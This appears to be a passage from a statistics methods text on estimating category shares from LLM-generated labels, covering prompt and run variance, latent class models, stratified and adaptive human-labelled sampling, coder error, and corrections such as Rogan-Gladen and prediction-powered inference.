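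Labels can differ much more between LLMs than between runs of the same LLM. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four LLMs labelled the same random fifth of a collection of Bengali social media posts. Their kappa was 0.56 for sentiment, 0.41 for topic and about zero for sarcasm. Each LLM might still have labelled sarcasm very consistently from run to run, so a researcher who used only one of them would have had no warning of this disagreement.

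Camuffo and colleagues turn these checks into a protocol that sets the number of prompt wordings, runs per wording, and models. For a single label per item, their minimum is three wordings, ten runs per wording and one model. They recommend three to five wordings, 20 runs per wording and two models, or up to 200 calls per item. At that upper limit, 500 chat logs would take 100,000 calls, as many as labeling the whole corpus once. These numbers are defaults, and they leave the best allocation to future simulations.

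The protocol also sets thresholds in advance. If kappa between wordings or models falls below 0.4, people should review the items or the researcher should revise the design. The researcher keeps a fixed audit set with known labels and reruns the LLM on it whenever the model version or settings change. This can reveal a change in the LLM during a project, which reruns on a single afternoon would miss.

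### Which parts of the variance shrink

Messing splits the variance of LLM labels into components and calculates how each one contributes to the variance of an average. For one LLM at one temperature, and without the terms for temperature, the formula is

Var(share) = σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(item × prompt)/(nP) + σ²(run)/(nPk),

where n is the number of items, P the number of wordings and k the number of runs per wording. The term σ²(item × prompt) covers cases where a new wording changes the labels of particular items, beyond its overall effect on the share. The divisors show what reduces each component.

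| Source of variation | In the chat-log example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Some logs get flags and others do not | More logs |
| Runs | Identical calls give a log different labels | More logs, wordings or runs |
| Prompt | One wording yields more flags overall | More wordings |
| Item × prompt | Wordings differ on particular logs | More logs or wordings |
| Model | One LLM flags more logs overall | More models, if the target is an average over models |
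| Item × model | LLMs differ on particular logs | More logs or models |

The item component also drops out if the target is the LLM's share in this corpus and every log has a label.

Suppose that rewording the prompt shifts the share of flagged logs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher who labels 2,000 logs once, with one wording, has a total standard deviation of 1.24 points. Labelling 100,000 logs reduces it only to 1.01 points, because nearly all of the remaining variation comes from the wording. The usual formula would give 0.105 points for those 100,000 logs. Averaging over five wordings would reduce their total to about 0.46 points, if the wordings mostly give the same log the same label. Running one wording five times would make almost no difference.

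Messing simulated the same problem with variances taken from ratings of political ideology. Nominal 95% intervals from one prompt, one LLM and one temperature covered the target 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. Using three prompts raised coverage to around 55%, and adding three LLMs raised it to about 85%.

How the variance splits between sources depends heavily on the task. For the ideology ratings, three LLMs scored 150 items eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 54,000 calls. On a five-point scale, differences between items within a topic made up 72.4% of the variance, and the residual, which includes run-to-run changes, made up 9.1%. When the LLMs had to choose the more conservative of two responses, the item differences fell to 13.1% and the residual rose to 31.4%. The share due to the choice of LLM rose from 1.7% to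 20.7%. A small change in probability can flip a forced choice, and the same is true of yes-or-no labels.

A small pilot can identify the largest variance component. Messing suggests using at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, which takes 180 calls for one LLM. Estimates from such small pilots are rough. The variance projected from a pilot with 30 items and three wordings was within 5.8% of the full study's variance for forced choice, but 25.5% too low for the five-point scale.

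The prompt component is the hardest to interpret because the formula treats the wordings as a random sample from all the wordings a researcher might have used, and nobody has a list of those. An LLM wrote most of Messing's variants as close paraphrases, so Messing regards the resulting estimates as a lower bound. Intervals based on only three wordings also tend to be too narrow, with coverage of 80% to 90% instead of 95%.

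Better models may not agree more with each other. In a small side study of safety ratings by Messing, disagreements between models over particular items made up 60.6% of the variance for three leading closed models from spring 2026, compared with 28.3% for three open-weight models.

### Five runs that agree and are wrong

A user writes: "My doctor has moved my appointment to Thursday. Please write a short reply saying that I can come." A human coder does not flag this log, because it asks for no medical advice. An LLM that flags every mention of a doctor flags it in all five runs, and would probably flag it in all of fifty. The log therefore scores well on every measure of stability, even though the LLM's label differs from the human coder's.

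The same thing can happen on a large scale. Suppose people have also coded the 1,000 logs in the rerun subsample, and the researcher compares the human labels with the majority vote of the LLM's five runs. The LLM makes 45 false alarms and 20 misses, as in the earlier comparison with human labels.

| | Logs | Majority label wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs agree | 950 | 45 | 4.7% |
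| Runs disagree | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

Unstable logs are much more likely to have a wrong label, so instability is a useful warning. But they are rare, and more than two-thirds of the errors are in logs where all the runs agree. If those unanimous logs contain 33 false alarms and 12 misses, having people recheck only the 50 unstable logs moves the share from 12.5% to 12.1%, still far from the human coders' 10%.

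*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), an early study of GPT-4, also found that changes between runs can warn of errors but don't reveal all of them. The study replicated 27 labelling tasks from recent social science articles, using datasets in password-protected archives that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-4 labelled every text at least five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the consistency score was the proportion of runs that gave the most common label. About 85% of the labels were fully consistent, and these were 19.4% more accurate than the others. Yet in nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the true positives or produced more false positives than true ones. Pangakis and Wolken therefore used consistency to find texts for human review, but not to judge the quality of the labels.

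Özkan and colleagues had two people label a random 50 of their repositories. GPT-4o's majority label matched the first person's label on 45 (90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%) and contradicted both people on the other five. GPT-4o's votes were split on only about 5% of repositories in the full set, which would be two or three in a sample of 50. Its votes were therefore probably unanimous for some of the five errors.

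Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares such errors to those of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Averaging over several LLMs helps if they make different mistakes, but it doesn't remove an error they all share.

### What reruns show without human labels

Rerunning the LLM can be used to estimate the probability that it flags each log, but gives no information about what a human coder would decide. Two corpora could have matching flagging probabilities, log for log, but completely different human labels, and no number of reruns would reveal this difference.

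Even so, a researcher without human labels can learn several things:

- The share that the LLM would report on average over many runs, and how much a single run departs from it.
- How far the share moves with the wording or the model.
- Which items are borderline for the LLM, and so worth a person's time.
- A minimum error rate. If four runs flag a log and one does not, at least one of the five labels is wrong. In the example, at least 1.4% of all labels must be wrong.

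The last point also applies to two different models. If two LLMs disagree on 8% of the logs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those logs, so their error rates add up to at least 8%. There is no corresponding maximum, because both could be wrong wherever they agree. To estimate error rates from the labels alone, the researcher has to make assumptions about how the errors arise.

### Latent class models for repeated labels

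A latent class model treats each item's true label as unobserved and estimates it from repeated ratings. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known version in 1979, for human raters. Its simplest form has three unknowns: the prevalence of the category, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The model assumes that an item's ratings are independent of each other given its true label.

Under this assumption, we can infer the error rates from the pattern of agreement. If the prevalence is 10%, the false alarm rate 5% and the miss rate 20%, five independent ratings of 1,000 logs would give roughly the counts in the first row of this table. The second row repeats the counts from the rerun subsample.

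| Runs that flag the log | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if runs were independent | 696 | 184 | 24 | 22 | 41 | 33 |
| Observed | 850 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

The first row has one peak at zero, from the truly negative items, and a smaller one around four, from the truly positive items. The sizes of the peaks give the prevalence, and their positions give the error rates. Three ratings per item are enough to work out the prevalence and both error rates, provided that Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is above zero, meaning the LLM flags truly positive items more often than truly negative ones.

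The observed counts are quite different, because the LLM makes most of its mistakes on the same logs every time. In the simple model, agreement between runs implies accuracy, so fitting it to these counts gives a prevalence of about 13%, a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 9%. According to the human labels, the correct figures are 10%, 5% and 20%.

Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption on 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. They measured the intraclass correlation separately among correct and incorrect answers, so that real differences between the two groups would not inflate it. On the 150 items from the easier of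 two benchmarks, where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93.

k ratings with correlation ρ carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, five ratings are equivalent to 1.19 independent ones, ten to 1.22, and infinitely many to 1.25. In Zhang and Martinez's data, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The simple model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false alarm rate never contained the value from the human labels.

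Their alternative, the beta-binomial latent class model, gives every item its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The average probability is the false alarm rate for true negatives and one minus the miss rate for true positives. An item's ratings are independent only once its probability is fixed. One additional parameter, ρ, controls how much these probabilities vary. When ρ is high, a 5% false alarm rate can mean that the LLM flags about one true negative in twenty almost every time and the rest almost never, as in the example with the doctor's appointment.

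The model now has four unknowns, and four ratings per item are not always enough to determine them. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which prevalences of 50% and 25%, combined with different error rates and correlations, produce exactly the same distribution of four ratings. Five ratings are enough for almost all parameter values. If ρ is 1, all ratings of an item are identical and no number of them is enough. Reruns at temperature zero can come close to this case.

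On the easier dataset, the new model's 95% intervals contained the correct false alarm rate in 90% of settings, but only because they were very wide. They averaged 53 percentage points, about twelve times the width of the simple model's intervals. In simulations with ten ratings, the intervals for the prevalence contained the true value 75% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and only 44% of the time at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the estimated prevalence was as biased as the share from a single run.

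The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the running example, 100 logs have five flags out of five, and the counts alone don't show how many of them are true positives. The model estimates that number from the relatively few logs with split votes, assuming a beta distribution and the same ρ for both groups. If the errors follow another pattern, the estimate can be wrong, and this may not be detectable from the labels.

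The model's accuracy depends on J. In Zhang and Martinez's data, the estimated prevalence was off by an average of 34 percentage points when J was below 0.2, 12 points when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, 4.6 points between 0.5 and 0.8, and 2.7 points above 0.8. The chat-log example has a J of 0.75, and an error of 4.6 points would make its estimate less accurate than the raw share, which is off by only 2.5 points. A larger sample than Zhang and Martinez's 100 to 150 items per dataset might reduce that error.

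Without human labels, a researcher cannot verify that J is large, or even above zero. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before relying on the model. Human labels also improve the estimates directly. In the settings with J above zero, revealing the true label for 10% of items reduced the average error in the prevalence from 12.2 points to 2.7. A simple random sample would probably help less, because the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true proportion of positives. The labels did not make the model better at classifying individual items.

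The beta-binomial model is most useful when a researcher needs a probability for each item or cannot get a proper sample of human labels. To estimate a category's share, Zhang and Martinez themselves prefer methods that use a random human-labelled sample, because these methods are valid whatever pattern the LLM's errors follow.

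## Drawing and coding the human-labelled subsample

Every chat log in the corpus had the same chance of being selected for the simple random sample of 1,000. People flagged 100 of the sampled logs, so the estimated share of all logs in the corpus that people would flag is 10%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. This estimate does not use the LLM's labels. Since the LLM has labelled every log, the researcher can combine its labels with the same 1,000 human labels to get a narrower interval.

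### Sampling within each LLM label

Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the LLM label defines the strata: 12,500 flagged logs and 87,500 unflagged ones. Let W be a stratum's share of the corpus, 0.125 or 0.875, and let p be the share of its coded logs that people flag. The stratified estimate weights each p by the size of its stratum:

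p̂ = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂.

In the example, people flag 64% of the logs that the LLM flagged (80 of 125) and 2.3% of the rest (20 of 875). The estimate is 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, or 10%.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add up. Applying the variance formula for a subsample share to each stratum gives

Var(p̂) = W₁²(1 − n₁/N₁)S₁²/n₁ + W₂²(1 − n₂/N₂)S₂²/n₂,

where N is the number of logs in a stratum, n the number that people code, and S² the variance of the human labels, almost exactly p(1 − p). It is 0.230 among the flagged logs and 0.022 among the unflagged ones.

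If the researcher splits the 1,000 labels in proportion to the strata (125 and 875), the interval is plus or minus 1.4 points. It is narrower than before because stratifying fixes the share of flagged logs in the sample, which varies by chance in a simple random sample. A researcher who has already drawn a simple random sample can get nearly the same precision by applying the weights afterwards.

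The best split makes n proportional to WS, rather than to W alone as in a proportional split. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. An extra label in a stratum lowers the variance by about (WS/n)², so the split is best when this quantity is equal in both strata. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), which traces newer methods back to survey sampling, gives the rule as labelling more units where prediction errors vary most. The LLM label is constant within a stratum, so its errors vary exactly as much as the human labels do. For the chat logs, WS is 0.125 × 0.480 = 0.060 for flagged logs and 0.875 × 0.149 = 0.131 for unflagged logs, so 31.5% of the labels should go to flagged logs.

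| Flagged logs coded | Unflagged logs coded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 (proportional) | 875 | ±1.4 points |
| 315 (best) | 685 | ±1.2 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±1.3 points |
| 800 | 200 | ±1.9 points |

A simple random sample would need about 2,500 logs to match the best split. The last row is no better than a simple random sample of 1,000, because 200 unflagged logs are too few to measure how many positives the LLM misses.

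According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling strata at different rates saves the most human reviews when the LLM predicts human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in another. Sampling every stratum at the same rate uses many reviews on any large stratum that the LLM predicts well, where they add little precision.

### What a pilot must supply

The LLM labels give the size of each stratum, but the best split also depends on how much the human labels vary within it. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this variation before coding begins. It therefore builds the strata from LLM predictions and other features that a computer can extract. Such predictions cost little, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 25,996 student essays for about $4.51.

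A pilot gives rough estimates of the missing numbers, the human-positive shares in each stratum. Rough estimates are enough because labelling anywhere from about 200 to 450 flagged logs gives an interval of 1.2 points. The main danger is that the pilot finds no positives in the unflagged stratum, which happens about 10% of the time with 100 unflagged logs. The formula would then allocate every remaining label to the flagged stratum. In that case, the researcher should assume a small positive share for the unflagged stratum, such as 1% or 2%.

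If a low share in the pilot leads the researcher to collect fewer further labels in that stratum, pooling the pilot labels with the later ones makes the estimate slightly too low on average. This happens because the pilot gets more weight when its share is too low than when it is too high. Leaving the pilot labels out of the final estimate avoids this bias.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) replaces the pilot with predictions from the automatic scores. To get a stratum's working variance, it adds the average uncertainty about each item's human label to the variation in predicted labels across items. For yes-or-no labels, this sum reduces to s(1 − s), where s is the average predicted probability of a "yes". If the LLM's probabilities average 60% among flagged logs and 3% among unflagged ones, the split is 291 flagged and 709 unflagged logs. If an overconfident LLM gave averages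 of 95% and 0.1%, the split would be 496 and 504, and the interval would still be only 1.3 points. The predictions affect only the split, because the estimate uses the human labels.

### Known probabilities and held-out logs

Researchers can compute the weights in the stratified estimate only because they know each log's probability of selection. If coders chose logs that looked interesting, the researchers would not know how many other logs each one represents.

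Every log must also have a probability above zero of being sampled. If people checked only the 12,500 flagged logs to save time, they would confirm 64% of them, or 8,000, but learn nothing about the other 87,500. The share of all logs that humans would label positive could then be anything from 8% to 95.5%. A very small probability causes a milder problem. If the researcher codes one in 1,000 unflagged logs, each missed positive in the sample adds a full percentage point to the estimate.

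The human-labelled subsample must exclude any logs that the researcher used to write the prompt or to choose between prompts. Fang and colleagues give two reasons. A prompt that a researcher has repeatedly adjusted to fit certain items works better on those items than on new ones. And when a researcher compares several prompts on the same items, the highest score is partly due to luck.

In the extreme case, a prompt would fit its development logs perfectly, and human coders would flag every log the LLM flagged and none of the others. The stratified estimate from those logs would be 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0 = 12.5%, the same as the raw share, with a standard error of zero. The researcher would then have the most confidence in an estimate that corrected nothing.

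Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the labelled items to develop prompts, 40–60% to select one and 20–30% to evaluate it. With 1,000 labels, this would leave only 200 to 300 for calculating the interval, making it about twice as wide. To keep the interval at 1.2 points, the researcher has to code 1,000 new logs after finalising the prompt. The development logs can still count towards the corpus total as a small stratum in which people have coded every log.

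### Rare categories and enriched samples

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalised stories make distant policy risks feel closer. Participants described what had and hadn't worked in the task, and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 10.3% of their answers as revealing an attitude settled before the study. To validate these labels, two people coded 100 random answers and an enriched sample of 100 more, 55 of which an earlier prompt had flagged.

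The random subsample of 100 answers contained only about ten positives. The LLM flagged ten and the first coder nine. They disagreed on five answers, so the LLM found seven of the coder's nine positives, and raw agreement was 95%. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.39 to 0.93. If the LLM had missed one more of the coder's positives, kappa would have been 0.63.

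On all 200 answers, kappa was 0.91. The LLM was only slightly more accurate on the enriched 100, disagreeing with the first coder on three answers compared with five in the random 100. But about half of the enriched answers were positive, so the agreement expected by chance was 50%, compared with 83% in the random 100, and this raised kappa. Ashkinaze and colleagues report both kappas and warn that selecting answers by an LLM label can inflate agreement with the LLM.

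Enrichment distorts other figures too. Suppose people code 300 flagged and 700 unflagged chat logs, close to the best split.

| | People flag | People do not flag | Logs in corpus per coded log |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM flags | 192 | 108 | 41.7 |
| LLM does not flag | 16 | 684 | 125 |

Without weights, the human share appears to be 20.8% (208 out of 1,000) and sensitivity appears to be 92% (192/208). Sensitivity is too high because the sample contains too few of the logs where the LLM can miss a positive. Multiplying each count by its weight gives 8,000 positives that the LLM found and 2,000 that it missed, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80% and the correct share of 10%. Kappa needs the same weights, although here it happens to be 0.68 with or without them, because the flagged logs contain more errors as well as more positives, and the two effects on kappa offset each other.

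Kish's effective sample size, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends reporting, can understate the precision of a weighted sample because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the labels. It is usually computed as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For these 1,000 logs it is 873, although the interval is as narrow as one from 2,500 simple random labels. The figure of 873 does describe the loss of precision if the researcher reuses the sample to study a category unrelated to the weights.

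Stratifying also helps with rarer categories, but the interval can be too narrow when the sample contains few of the positives the LLM missed. Suppose people would flag only 1% of the logs, and the LLM has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. A simple random sample of 1,000 gives an interval of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, and the best stratified split reduces this to 0.3. But that split includes only 833 logs that the LLM did not flag, and these contain an average of 1.7 missed positives. In about 18% of samples they contain none, and the formula then estimates that stratum's variance as zero, which makes the interval too narrow. The researcher can reduce this risk by dividing the unflagged logs further, for example by whether a second LLM flags them, so that most of the missed positives fall into a small stratum.

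### Choosing logs by the LLM's confidence

The researcher can also give each log its own probability of selection. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the continuous version of Neyman's rule, in which this probability is proportional to the square root of the log's contribution to the variance. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) estimate this contribution from the LLM's confidence as part of their method, confidence-driven inference.

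1. The LLM labels every text, and a second prompt asks it for the probability that its answer is correct.
2. As people code texts, a prediction model learns how the LLM's squared error depends on its stated confidence. The researchers refit the model after every 50 or 100 texts or so.
3. Each text gets a selection probability π proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget.
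4. The estimate of a share is the average, over all texts, of λĤ + (H − λĤ)ξ/π. Here Ĥ is the LLM label, H is the human label, and ξ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ between 0, which ignores the LLM labels, and 1, which uses them fully.

Dividing by π is the inverse-probability correction. For example, with π = 0.05 and λ = 1, a log that the LLM flags and people would not contributes 1 to the average if nobody codes it and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19 if someone does. Over repeated draws, its mean contribution is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the human label. Selecting doubtful logs therefore does not bias the estimate.

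Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities from studies of politeness, views on global warming and political bias. The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 used alone, at least 25% fewer. With 500 human labels, its confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 97% of the time, against a target of 90%.

Choosing texts by confidence helped much less with estimating the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles than with the other three quantities, which measured associations between wording and labels. For the two shares, 500 human labels chosen this way gave effective sample sizes 30% and 64% above 500. Combining LLM labels with a uniform random sample already gave gains of 21% and 61%. For a single share, two or three strata may therefore be enough.

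A bad confidence score can make the estimate less precise than uniform sampling would, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge. Adjusting λ limits the harm from bad LLM labels but can't undo a bad choice of texts. The estimate is still valid, though. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such designs, explains that the score only has to be informative, because the estimator corrects for the selection probability actually used.

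### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A team that wants to check its interval as it codes, and stop once the interval is narrow enough, can't use an ordinary interval. If the team checks a 95% interval at ten equally spaced points, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the target is about 19%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026) provides a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the target. For each candidate value of the share, the method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value for which the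 gambler does. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the team can check the interval as often as it likes.

The texts arrive in random order, and the method randomly selects which ones a person labels. Each text has the same probability of selection until there are at least 30 human labels. The method then uses those labels to estimate how unpredictable the human label is for each new text, and sets the text's probability of selection in proportion to that estimate, with a fixed minimum above zero.

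On three real datasets, the method needed roughly 10% to 25% fewer human labels than the best alternative that also permits early stopping. It needed about 870 labels instead of 1,100 to get an interval ten points wide for how often an LLM agreed with human preferences, and 616 instead of 742 for the share of misinformation in headlines.

Even with these savings, the design needs more human labels than a sample whose size is fixed in advance. With a fixed size, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width around the misinformation share of 55% takes about 380 human labels and no LLM. The option to stop at any time therefore added more labels than the LLM saved. That option is most useful when texts keep arriving, or when the researcher can't guess how many labels are needed.

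In the same paper's simulations, choosing texts with uncertain LLM labels did about as well as uniform sampling, and choosing texts to which the LLMs gave different labels did markedly worse. The best probability of selecting a text depends on how unpredictable its human label is, and an LLM's label can be uncertain even when people find the text easy to label. Both adaptive methods deal with this by learning from the human labels as they come in.

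### Errors in the human labels

All the intervals so far treat the human labels as correct, so coders should at least work without seeing the LLM's labels. In the sample of 1,000 chat logs, where the LLM made 45 false alarms and 20 misses, suppose coders who see the LLM's labels accept half of its mistakes. They would flag 112 or 113 logs instead of 100, and the estimated share would rise to about 11.3%.

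Ashkinaze and colleagues followed a good routine. Their two coders practised on three sets of 20 answers, discussed every disagreement and then fixed the codebook. None of those 60 answers entered the validation sample. Each coder then labelled all 200 answers independently, without seeing the LLM's labels and with the enriched answers in shuffled order. The coders' kappa with each other was 0.83. The LLM's kappa was 0.91 with the coder who had turned the codebook into the prompt, but only 0.80 with the other, which suggests that checking an LLM against the prompt's author alone can overstate its accuracy.

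People also miss more positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform where 20% of the images to be labelled showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They varied how common blasts were among the items that came with feedback. People missed fewer blasts when this mix was balanced, and also when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For the chat logs, the best stratified split already raises the share of positives among the items coders see from 10% to 22%, and the researcher can balance the practice set as well.

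Even modest coder errors matter when the interval is 1.2 points. Suppose careful expert review would put the share at 10%, but ordinary coders miss 15% of the positives and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. They would flag about 9% of the corpus, and the 95% interval would contain the expert share only about 60% of the time. Random errors don't cancel out either, because in a rare category they add more false positives than false negatives, as the LLM's errors do.

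Having two people code each log reveals some of these errors, but both may make the same mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses this by sending a random subset of the coded items to an expert adjudicator, who makes the final decision. The subset includes a larger share of the disagreements, but also some items on which the coders agree. For example, if two coders disagree on 60 of 1,000 logs, the adjudicator might review half of those 60 and a tenth of the other 940, or 124 logs in all.

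The method first predicts the adjudicator's label for every coded item from the two human labels, the LLM's score and other known features. It then corrects these predictions with the adjudicator's actual decisions, dividing each prediction error by the item's probability of adjudication, so that an error in a log on which the two human labels agree counts ten times. Finally, it uses the corrected predictions instead of the human labels to correct the LLM's labels for the full corpus.

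Chew and Williams simulated this 1,000 times with 50,000 items, of which two people coded a tenth. In their middle scenario, an adjudicator reviewed about a quarter of the coded items. They compared three ways of estimating the category's share:

| Labels used to correct the LLM | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the coders | 57% | 2.7 points |
| Adjudicated labels only | 94% | 7.5 points |
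| Coders' and adjudicated labels | 95% | 6.7 points |

The majority vote was nearly right on average over the 1,000 simulations, but its error had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, more than the interval's half-width of 1.3 points. With noisier coders, a weaker automatic score and fewer adjudications, the interval's coverage fell to 43%. Under those conditions, the coders' labels added almost nothing to the adjudicated ones.

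Chew and Williams found that coding 10% to 20% of the items and adjudicating 10% to 25% of those worked well in their settings. The team has to plan both samples in advance and record the selection probabilities. If the adjudicator has seen only disagreements, the method can't recover errors that both coders made.

The interval then estimates the share of the corpus that the adjudicator would put in the category under this codebook or, without adjudication, the share that these coders would find. It accounts for the random choice of logs, but not for the possibility that other coders or another expert would apply the same rules more strictly.

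## Correcting the total and bootstrapping the corrected figure

A correction uses the 1,000 human-labelled logs to remove the error in the LLM's raw share of 12.5%, while keeping some of the precision of labelling the whole corpus. It is worth using if its interval is narrower than the ±1.9 percentage points from the human labels alone. Two corrections are common, one from medical screening that divides by Youden's J and one from survey sampling that subtracts the LLM's average error.

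### Dividing by Youden's J

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. It uses the LLM's error rates to calculate what share of logs people would flag, given the observed raw share. Let θ be the share people would flag, p the raw share, Se the LLM's sensitivity and Sp its specificity.

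1. The LLM flags a proportion Se of the logs that people would flag and a proportion 1 − Sp of the rest, so p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).
2. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = Jθ + (1 − Sp), where J = Se + Sp − 1.
3. Solving for θ gives θ = (p − (1 − Sp))/J.

In the example, the corrected share is (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.10. The LLM would flag 5% of the logs even if nobody had asked for medical advice, so real requests raise the flagged share by 7.5 percentage points, to 12.5%. A real request is 75 percentage points more likely to be flagged than any other log (80% against 5%), so a rise of 7.5 points means that 10% of the logs are real requests.

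All three inputs are estimates, and errors in them affect the corrected share very differently.

| Input | Standard error | Shift in the corrected share per point of error | Resulting standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.73 points | 1.2 points | 0.87 points |
| Sensitivity | 4.0 points | 0.13 points | 0.53 points |
| Raw share | 0.11 points | 1.33 points | 0.14 points |

The shifts are (1 − θ)/J, θ/J and 1/J. Specificity matters most, although the subsample measures it far more precisely than sensitivity, because 90% of the logs are negatives and a small change in the false alarm rate adds or removes many flags. The squares of the last column add up to the variance:

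Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/n₁]/J²,

where N is the number of logs with only an LLM label, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of human negatives and positives in the subsample. The standard error is 1.03 points and the 95% interval is plus or minus 2.0 points. That is slightly wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to LLM judges, which are LLMs that grade other models' answers. To calculate their interval, they add one correct and one wrong label to each group before computing the error rates, which helps when the groups are small. For the chat logs, sensitivity becomes 81/102 and specificity 856/902, and the interval runs from 8.0% to 12.1%.

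They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 answers with LLM labels and 200 with human labels. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true shares, and their 95% intervals contained the true share close to 95% of the time throughout. At most of those shares, intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true one. On Chatbot Arena, they used a tenth of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

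The formula can also return impossible values. With the same error rates, a raw share of 4% would give a corrected share of −1.3%. Lee and colleagues cut intervals off at 0 and 1, but a negative estimate is still a reason to check whether the specificity estimated from the subsample applies to the corpus.

### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route that needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. They compute the LLM's average error on the human-labelled items and subtract it from the LLM's figure for the other items:

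θ̂ = p − average of (LLM label − human label).

In the subsample of 1,000 logs, the LLM flagged 25 too many. The average error is 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected share is 12.5% − 2.5% = 10%. Survey statisticians have long used this method, called the difference estimator, for shares and averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other figures.

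The variance has two parts, one for each term in the formula:

Var(θ̂) = σ²(error)/n + σ²(LLM)/N.

The error is 1 for the 45 false alarms, −1 for the 20 misses and 0 for the other 935 logs, so its variance is 0.065 − 0.025² = 0.064, compared with 0.09 for the human labels. The same 1,000 logs therefore give a more precise estimate of the LLM's average error than of the human share. The second part adds little because N is 99,000. The 95% interval is plus or minus 1.6 points.

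The gain can be much larger when the predictions are good. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of galaxies that people had labelled as having spiral arms or not. Showing that more than a fifth of the galaxies had spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with the correction, compared with 449 using human labels alone. For forest loss in the Amazon, the numbers were 21 and 35. In both cases, an interval that treated the predictions as real data missed the true share.

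### A weight for the LLM labels

The same estimator can be written with the human share first:

θ̂ = h + λ(p − pₛ),

where h is the human share in the subsample, pₛ is the LLM's share in the subsample and p is its share in the corpus. With λ = 1 this is the plain prediction-powered estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the LLM. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed estimating the best weight from the data, which they call power tuning.

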